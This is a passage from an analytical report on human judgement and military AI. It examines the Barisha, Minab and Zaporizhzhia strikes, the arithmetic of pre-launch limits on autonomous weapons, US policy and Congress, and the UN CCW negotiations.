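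The aircraft experiments provide only weak evidence about the effect of time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined a shorter time limit with hidden features, so the effect of the time limit alone is unclear. A limit on pace is also practical only where the force chooses the timing, as with an attack on a supply depot that a commander can delay. The crew of a Patriot battery has to respond before an incoming missile arrives.

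Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. A headquarters might then have its reviewers check only the target nominations with the lowest confidence scores. This would be efficient if high scores were reliable, but mistakes with high scores would go unreviewed. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of high-scoring nominations.

#### Training

The aircraft experiments give some reason to expect that education helps. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice, with the share of their changes that were improvements rising from around 50 per cent to nearly 70. But people in the middle of the knowledge index followed the AI most often, so a short introductory course might make officers rely on it more. Horowitz and Kahn also did not train anyone, and people who already know about AI differ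 from others in many ways, so their knowledge may not be what improved their decisions.

After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training for Patriot crews, taught operators to question the system's classifications and introduced more oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley welcomes these changes but says training did not become substantially longer and soldiers still left the job before they were truly proficient. He calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". By 2017 he was no longer sure what adequate training would be.

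There was no untrained group to compare these crews with, so nobody can say how many mistakes the new training prevented. In later tests of Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when operators faced unscripted situations they had not trained for.

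## Three strikes followed from data to impact

The US military investigated the Patriot and Vincennes accidents and published much of what it found. It has disclosed far less about recent strikes that involved neural networks, and Russia has disclosed nothing, so outsiders depend on survivors, unnamed officials and wreckage. For three strikes, these sources are good enough to trace each decision from the data to the impact and to ask who could have stopped the attack.

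### Barisha, Syria, October 2019

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. One of them, Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, later told the American broadcaster NPR that helicopters arrived and suddenly hit them. His friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

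Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book. As Shabibi retells it, most US surveillance was focused on the compound, and Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

If this account is right, the network correctly identified a vehicle, but the label did not show whether the people inside were fighters coming to al-Baghdadi's aid or labourers on their way home. If they were labourers, the mistake was a person's decision to treat the vehicle as a threat. Whether that mistake was reasonable depends on what else the commander had seen, how long the vehicle had been in view and where it seemed to be going.

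The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation, but never released the results. Whether the three men were civilians is therefore still disputed, although Barakat and the reporters who investigated say they all were. The link to Maven is less certain than the deaths, because it depends on matching the vehicle Manson says was detected with the one Barakat says was attacked. If the helicopters fired on more than one vehicle that night, the match could be wrong.

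Testers would normally count a missed vehicle as a failure of the detector. At Barisha, a miss might have let three men get home, though if the vehicle had carried fighters, detecting it could have saved American soldiers. A more sensitive detector gives a commander more objects to judge in the same few minutes. It protects civilians only if someone can identify them as civilians before firing.

### Minab, Iran, 28 February 2026

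The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, stood on the same block as a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning and phoned parents to collect their children. Many pupils were still at the school when the missiles hit.

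Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that highly accurate guided munitions, not stray weapons, had struck the school. Preliminary findings by US investigators, which The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March, also pointed to a targeting mistake, with a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the location officers had chosen.

#### How many people died

The first reported death tolls were higher than the later ones. Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died, and *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave at least 168. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official figure from 168 to 156, which includes a six-month-old foetus. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) then checked the names against independent sources. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026)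 reports that a UN fact-finding mission reached the same total as Airwars.

| Count | Reported by | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | The New York Times | at least 175 | most |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | Livingstone | at least 168 | more than 100 under 12 |
| Minab prosecutor, April | Airwars | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, updated October | Airwars | at least 157 | 123 |
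| UN fact-finding mission | EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |

The figure of 157 has the best support, because Airwars has a name for every person counted. Airwars puts the upper limit at 168. Iran had a reason to keep the higher number, which its footballers wore on pins at the World Cup. The prosecutor's lower count is therefore more credible than official wartime tolls usually are. Early counts were bound to be rough, because doctors could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies.

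#### How a school stayed on the target list

The building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separated the two between 2013 and 2016. The school's side of the fence lost its watchtowers and gained three entrances for the public, markings for a sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop US targets, still coded the building as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike.

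According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, at least one American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

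The Decoder also reports that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, its age cannot fully explain the strike, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the school. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, describes a 2018 satellite image that shows a football pitch, playground markings and rows for school assembly. Somebody either did not look at the target imagery or looked only to confirm that the building was still standing.

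Several checks stood between the database and the launch:

- When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to compare it with newer imagery. In March, unnamed officials told The New York Times that it was still an open question why nobody had double-checked the old data.
- Target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target, but US doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.
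- Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that they could have requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new images if something had looked odd. Nobody has established whether they did.
- The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office, and its work on updating the list stopped.
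- Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Erfan.
- Military lawyers review targets at each level of command. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) points out that a legal review based on the same old entry would not have exposed the error.

Most of these checks failed, or could have failed, because reviewers relied on the same database entry. Checking a different source would easily have revealed the mistake. Information about the school had been online for years, and Reuters found the school by searching Iranian business listings.

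The pace of the first day does not fully excuse the omission either. If comparing one planned target with a current image and a public map takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people. The military had years to prepare files on fixed sites such as this one, even if it had only days to compile the final list.

#### The March and September accounts

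In March, the officials who spoke to The New York Times thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and described a common kind of human error. A week later Albergotti went further, citing former officers and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was a deliberate target, probably from a list that Central Command had maintained for decades, while the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have prevented it.

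Bloomberg published a different account in September, citing people involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. According to EconoTimes, these people told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended attacking the site on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Erfan adds that some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but it did not. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates these findings, because the reviewers also blamed outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

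The two accounts largely concern different questions. People created the false entry and failed to correct it, as the March sources said. Misplaced trust in software may help explain why the entry remained until launch. The accounts conflict, however, over how much Maven contributed to choosing the site. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials insist Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. Both descriptions of Maven's role would be true if staff loaded an existing list into it and the software ranked the entries.

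Bloomberg's sources could draw on a nearly complete investigation, while the March sources were describing preliminary findings. But both groups were anonymous, and people under investigation may prefer to blame a program. Over-reliance on AI is a credible finding that outsiders cannot check until the Pentagon publishes the review.

Even in the September account, the error came from a label that people had entered, not from a network mistaking a school for a barracks. The software passed the label on and may have made it look better supported than it was by ranking it among fresh recommendations. Just Security warned in March that a system like Maven could give an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence". In the aircraft experiments, automation bias took a different form, with participants accepting wrong answers from an adviser. Some staff at Minab apparently relied on the software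 to perform a check that its maker says was not part of its function.

Similar errors happened long before Maven. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of an arms agency. Planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. This kind of mistake does not require neural networks, but a faster process can let more outdated entries lead to strikes before anyone looks at them.

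#### Palantir's denial and the changes to Maven

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first statement may fairly describe what the Pentagon had ordered. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so do not get them.

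After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes address the failure that the review reportedly found. They also suggest that software could have helped to prevent the strike. This is compatible with Palantir's denial, because a tool can lack a useful feature without malfunctioning.

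Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a discrepancy and nobody changes the record, the flag could be forgotten, like the analyst's note from 2019. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. New software will not quickly replace people who specialize in targeting, a career field that Shanahan said had withered over two decades. He said that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work.

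#### Who is responsible

EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to regard the strike as the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object. Just Security, discussing the preliminary findings in March, thought a conviction unlikely because the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court requires prosecutors to prove that someone intended to attack a civilian object. It considered a failure to verify the target a separate breach of the duty to take precautions. It suggested charging individuals with dereliction of duty, an American military offence that covers negligence. Prosecutors would still need to connect the failure to a particular person.

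That may be difficult. Whoever first listed the building as military was probably right at the time, and the analyst who noticed the school recorded it. Other people maintained the unconnected databases, created the coordinates, reviewed the list and approved the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, and nobody has reported that the software launched anything. But the person who approved the strike may have had no reason to doubt the file.

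Accounts also differ on whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles. Just Security counts three missiles and suggests that parents received calls between the first and the second. The UN mission counts two. A teacher quoted by Airwars said less than a minute passed between the first two impacts, while a Red Crescent doctor described staff moving children to the prayer room and phoning parents in that time. If the teacher is right, there was no time to assess the first strike, and only a check before launch could have saved anyone.

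The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us." The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* covered a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the case. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings the same month.

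Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the 3 November elections before publishing anything. By 26 November they had still published nothing, according to O'Connor. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

### Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the attack in August, and *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (The Insider and Meduza, 2026) describes its findings. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

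According to the Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage, Russian operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station. It carried stored images of the terrain to keep it on course. They say it selected a target by itself on the last stretch of the flight, using a network reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to steer round a nearby building and exploded there before reaching the target.

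The evidence that nobody was flying the fatal drone is fairly strong. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers of a kind sold for robotics, and they could read the terrain images and code on one that was not encrypted. They said the code listed the kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but said it does not sell these computers in Russia.

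This evidence has two limits. The investigators were mostly Ukrainian, and the wreckage they showed the American reporters came from two other drones. The explosion is also weak evidence about target recognition, because the drone did not reach its target. The computers and code indicate what such drones could do, but not which object this one had selected or whether it had recognised that object correctly. The immediate failure may have been in navigation, which could also fail in a cruise missile that has no network for choosing targets.

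The missing radio link still mattered because no pilot could watch the video and then steer round the building, turn away on seeing people, or hit the station as planned. It also meant that Ukrainian jamming could not bring the drone down by cutting its connection. Any judgement the Russian operators exercised came before launch, when they could not know who would be buying petrol when the drone arrived.

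Better software would not necessarily have saved lives. A drone that navigated perfectly and recognised every propane tank would still have set off an explosion at a petrol station in a city, and could have killed more than three people. That would count as a success in a test of accuracy. A petrol station can become a military objective if an army refuels there, but identifying propane tanks does not show whether an army has done so. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' concern that such drones leave machines to interpret the laws of war. This drone had no law to interpret, because the people who put propane tanks on its list and sent it to that address had already decided what to attack.

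### A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut

Such a drone may have killed someone before Zaporizhzhia. In 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. According to his account, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks.

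The claim rests on the maker's word, without the wreckage and code that investigators had in Zaporizhzhia. Kokhanovskyy has an interest in showing that the technology works, because he wants Ukraine to relax its rules, which currently forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. But admitting to a test that many governments would condemn carries some risk for him and for Ukraine.

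As described, the instruction was much broader than the Russian one. The quadcopters could attack anything they met, while the Zaporizhzhia drone had a named destination and a particular kind of object to find. Yet the Bakhmut test reportedly killed only soldiers, and the Russian drone killed only civilians. The most likely reason is that a front line contains few civilians, though there may be some. Wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects, may also be there. A network set to destroy everything cannot exclude them, so distinguishing lawful targets from protected people depends entirely on whoever chooses the area and the moment.

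Ten drones killing two soldiers is also too small a result to establish that the drones are reliable. It would not show how many other objects the quadcopters ignored or attacked, or what they would have done if an ambulance had driven past. Ukraine has continued to test drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

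### What approval and accuracy could have changed

The four tests of human judgement (knowledge, time, power to refuse and a traceable responsible person) give different results for the three strikes.

| | Barisha | Minab | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A vehicle near the raid, with occupants of disputed status | A false entry in the target file, with the correct information in another tool | A petrol station, but not who would be there |
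| Time | Probably short, since the raid was under way | Years to correct the file, much less to finish the list | Before launch only |
| Power to refuse | The commander could hold fire | Officers could remove the site | None after launch |
| Responsible person | The ground commander | Many people in several agencies | Whoever chose the station and launched the drone |

A rule that a person must approve every attack would have affected only the Zaporizhzhia strike. At Barisha a commander called in the helicopters, and at Minab, by every account so far, people approved the target. Someone could formally have refused in both places, but the officers at Minab lacked the one fact that would have given them a reason to refuse, and the same may be true of the commander at Barisha.

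Defenders of military AI could fairly point out that none of the three strikes is a documented case of a neural network mislabelling an object. The label at Barisha was apparently correct, the one at Minab came from a person, and nobody has reported that the Russian drone mislabelled the target it failed to reach. Two also involved failures, in record-keeping and navigation, that were familiar to armed forces before they had neural networks.

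But these strikes are not a representative sample, so they cannot show that wrong labels are rare. Minab became known because more than a hundred children died in a building that reporters could find on a map. Barakat survived to describe the attack at Barisha, but the public did not learn of Maven's role for seven years. In Zaporizhzhia, some of the drones failed to explode, so their computers survived. If a network mistook a farmer's lorry for a rocket launcher on an empty road, the wreckage would not show why somebody had fired on it. The same gap in the records means that the comparison of strikes in Somalia cannot show what Maven changed.

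Three pieces of evidence would settle much of the dispute. For Barisha, the Pentagon could release the video the commander saw and the time between Maven's alert and the order to fire. For Minab, Maven's logs should show whether the site entered the system from an old list, where it ranked and who opened the file before approving it. For Zaporizhzhia, if the fatal drone's computer survived the explosion, it might show what the network had selected before the crash and whether the label was right.

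## Limits set before launch and the rules that would require them

Nobody could call back the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, so the people who sent it could exercise judgement only before it took off. The same applies to any autonomous weapon without a working radio link. A commander who cannot approve each strike can still set limits beforehand on what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Governments disagree about whether such limits amount to human control and whether the law should require them.

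### How much each limit helps

Suppose an autonomous weapon searches a district for military lorries and has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly attacking each civilian vehicle it passes. If it passes *n* civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

If the weapon passes 100 vehicles, the chance that it mistakes at least one for a target is 63 per cent. If the commander confines it to an area where it passes only 10, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The chance falls because there are fewer vehicles to mistake, not because the weapon is more accurate.

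A time limit works in a similar way. If the weapon passes 20 civilian vehicles an hour, it meets 10 in half an hour, 100 in five hours and 180 in the nine hours that a Harpy NG can reportedly stay up. The commander can also raise the threshold so that fewer civilian vehicles score high enough to trigger an attack. If that cut the error rate to 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack would change as follows:

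| Civilian vehicles passed | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
| 180 | 84% | 30% |

A higher threshold can reduce mistakes, but it also makes the weapon miss more real targets. Narrowing the target type can reduce mistakes too. Few civilian vehicles have tracks and a gun turret, so a weapon that may attack only tanks should make fewer errors than one that may attack any military vehicle.

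The formula assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be if many local farmers drive the same model of lorry. In the extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance that the weapon mistakes all 100 vehicles for targets and a 99 per cent chance that it mistakes none. The average is still one wrongful attack. Shrinking the area would not make a massacre less likely, but it would cut the number of vehicles attacked from 100 to 10, and limiting the weapon to one attack would cut it to one. If the errors are independent, that limit helps much less, because the weapon may well use its single attack on a civilian vehicle before it finds a military one.

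A supervisor who can abort attacks adds another check. If the supervisor stops half of the wrongful attacks, the chance of at least one wrongful attack among 100 vehicles falls from 63 to 39 per cent. But designers have to decide what the weapon does when it loses the radio link. If it breaks off the attack, an enemy can defeat it by jamming. If it carries on, jamming removes the supervisor's power to abort, and only the limits set before launch still apply.

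Those limits depend on accurate navigation. If the weapon's navigation can be wrong by up to 500 metres and it must never leave a square 3 kilometres on each side, the commander has to program a square of only 2 kilometres on each side, which is less than half the area. The commander also needs a reasonable idea of how many civilians are inside. A small square is useful only to someone who already knows roughly where the enemy is. Tighter limits therefore make the weapon more like a homing missile fired at a known target, and less useful to an army that wants to search for targets.

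### Targets that sensors cannot recognise

None of these limits enables a weapon to recognise a target whose status does not show in its appearance. Suppose 40 men in a valley carry rifles. Ten are fighters, and 30 are herders protecting their animals. A weapon that recognises armed men perfectly would attack all 40, and three quarters of its victims would be civilians. Confining it to a quarter of the valley might reduce the number of herders it killed to seven or eight, but not their share of the dead. Raising the threshold would not help, because the herders really are armed men. The commander would have to choose a place with no armed civilians, or a different kind of target.

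Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, thinks that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground. His *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier can look for other signs of what the child is doing. Training a system on more images of crouching children would not enable it to tell which, because the posture is the same in all four cases.

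Ramos's experience also shows the limits of human judgement. In Afghanistan in 2009, snipers, a machine-gun team and intercepted radio traffic all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software flagging contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome, and wants machines to inform such decisions without making them. The incident is a good argument for decision support, but it does not prove that a person would make fewer mistakes than an autonomous weapon, and Ramos's case against autonomy relies more on the example of the child by the road.

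### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 already requires some of these limits. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the period and area its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do this must stop or prompt the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status, and they must know how to switch its functions on and off.

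The directive, however, sets no maximum area or period and no minimum score. A commander who intended a weapon to search a whole province for a week could still comply. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure, so it leaves open whether a 63 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is acceptable.

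Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at both stages, joined by the head of research at the first and the head of acquisition at the second. The officials have to verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

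Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects do not need this approval, so the Phalanx gun is exempt. A weapon that patrolled in search of radars without supervision would need it. Any autonomous weapon meant to kill people would also need it, because the exemption covers only attacks on objects. The deputy defence secretary can waive the whole procedure in cases of "urgent military need".

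These requirements govern approval and do not prohibit any particular weapon, as the Pentagon said when it revised the directive in 2023, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Outsiders also cannot check how strict the reviews are or whether they have led the Pentagon to reject any dangerous proposals. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to identify weapons that had gone through a review.

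### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum ordering a revision within 90 days, by 3 September. The memorandum also requires annual reviews, and according to Small Wars Journal (2026), one of their aims is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That aim is narrower than protecting human judgement over each attack, because a weapon could operate as its commander ordered and still attack the wrong target.

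The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it may have issued one without publishing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that people outside the government can assess, and they cannot tell whether its limits on time and area still apply.

The US armed forces are meanwhile expanding their use of autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo's mission statement concerns speed, scale and cost.

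Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS make the military case for moving quickly. A Ukrainian or Russian attack with one small piloted drone typically takes three to six people, and jamming can cut the link most drones depend on. Russia learns from every attack its autonomous drones make, so they argue that for the United States "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They propose gaining that experience in training and exercises, where mistakes do less harm. Their argument is a strong reason to experiment but a weaker one to relax the review before a weapon goes to war, because the exercises should produce the evidence reviewers need.

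A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, objected to the pace of the revision. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops and civilians in host countries. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the letter asked for answers by 26 June.

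Gallego's argument does not depend on any view about human dignity. The Patriot shootdowns in 2003 killed friendly aircrew, so even a commander interested only in winning has reasons to want limits.

### Congress and the suppliers

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further than the directive in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the main provisions would require systems to allow human supervision, let people intervene in or end an attack, include a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Read literally, the supervision requirement could rule out a weapon that flies for hours without a radio link, which the directive permits after review.

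The draft would also write the Pentagon's review process into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reports of near misses could reveal a fault before anyone died. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check these systems, but the Pentagon had asked to cut the office's budget by two thirds, and a requirement for rigorous testing will achieve little without people to do the tests.

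The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and its one categorical ban covers decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association said it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would get through Congress. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

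A supplier can try to set limits through its contract instead. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

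Contract terms can set limits while governments argue about rules, but they cover only one supplier. The Pentagon turned to other companies, so Anthropic's refusal did not determine what the US military may do with language models in general.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a binding treaty. The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

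The report describes the weapons it covers by what they can do, whatever their designers intended. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations records, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained at the last session that the description covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a category, such as a type of vehicle. It treats a "specific group of targets" differently if the people carrying out the attack have determined the group themselves, for instance by identifying one particular formation. The Pentagon's directive draws a similar line. A weapon can count as semi-autonomous if its operator selects a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not if the operator only chooses a model of tank.

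The report affirms that human judgement and control are necessary for complying with the law of war, but it leaves room for disagreement about when people must exercise them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that in 2025 the chair had asked whether people could do so before a system selected and attacked a target. Italy described the final version as recognising judgement and control that people exercise "directly or indirectly". Turkey stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. On that reading, limits set before launch could satisfy the requirement, and each state could decide how tight to make them.

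Earlier drafts were stricter than the final version. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft that states received in August 2026 also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which ICRC (2026) linked to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version omits these four terms, as well as references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

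The chair describes the result more favourably. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, he says the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. This requirement preserves part of what "predictability" meant. But a commander might understand that a weapon makes mistakes without being able to predict where, and the word "reliability" addressed that problem more directly. Panama regretted that the report had also lost some practical guidance on applying human judgement.

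On 21 November the parties agreed to start developing international rules. The experts now have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The decision moves the talks from discussing elements to drafting rules, though states that oppose a treaty can still refuse one at the end.

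### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to target people directly. ICRC (2026) proposes that all other autonomous weapons be restricted to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks. These proposals therefore address both problems described above, weapons that have too many chances to make a mistake and targets that cannot be recognised by their appearance.

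Under the restriction to objects that are military by nature, some cases would need no calculation. A petrol station is not military by nature, even if an army refuels there, so an autonomous weapon could not lawfully search for its propane tanks. It also could not lawfully attack the men with rifles, whether they were herders or fighters.

The rule would also forbid some attacks that existing law allows. An autonomous weapon could not search for a civilian lorry carrying rockets. It also could not attack soldiers on a stretch of front with no civilians, such as those the Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly attacked near Bakhmut. Supporters can reply that an armed force could attack those soldiers with weapons controlled by a person, who could spare anyone wounded or surrendering. Whether the restriction is acceptable depends partly on how often jamming makes those human-controlled weapons useless.

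A ban on unpredictable weapons is hard to apply because two states could test the same weapon and disagree about whether a 10 per cent chance of a wrongful attack made its effects predictable enough. A ban on targeting people would be easier to understand, but inspectors might still struggle to verify it because a software update could add people to the list of targets.

### Existing law or new limits

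Russia told the September meeting that the law of war already applies in full to autonomous weapons and that it sees no convincing reason for further restrictions. It added that these weapons can reduce the harm of war and that states should choose their own forms of human control. India does not want rules to stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. Turkey opposes a binding treaty on the subject.

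Despite these objections, the United States praised the paragraphs on human judgement in the experts' report. But it asked for several more years of technical work on how existing law applies and when states should review a modified weapon. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practices. There is a reasonable case for flexibility, because a fixed limit of one hour might be far too long over a city and needlessly short over an empty sea, and a treaty can take years to amend.

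Austria replies that without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way, which could undermine it. Austria and South Africa want the talks to become negotiations, while Switzerland is open to combining binding rules with political commitments. A treaty could require commanders to set and record limits for every mission, and to justify them by the number of civilians and the weapon's measured error rate, instead of imposing one time limit everywhere. That would preserve flexibility and give investigators records to check.

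If every state defines human control for itself, as Russia proposes, Russia can argue that its operators controlled the Zaporizhzhia drone by choosing a petrol station. Claims that autonomous weapons reduce harm need supporting error rates and casualty records, and Russia has published neither for that attack.

Before the final session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the experts' work, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. But the talks work by consensus, so a majority is not enough. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere without Russia or the United States, but such a treaty would not bind two of the states whose use of autonomy matters most. It could still bind its own members and make it harder for others to buy their weapons. South Africa and South Korea warned against this route because rival sets of rules could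 divide the effort.

### Rules for decision-support software

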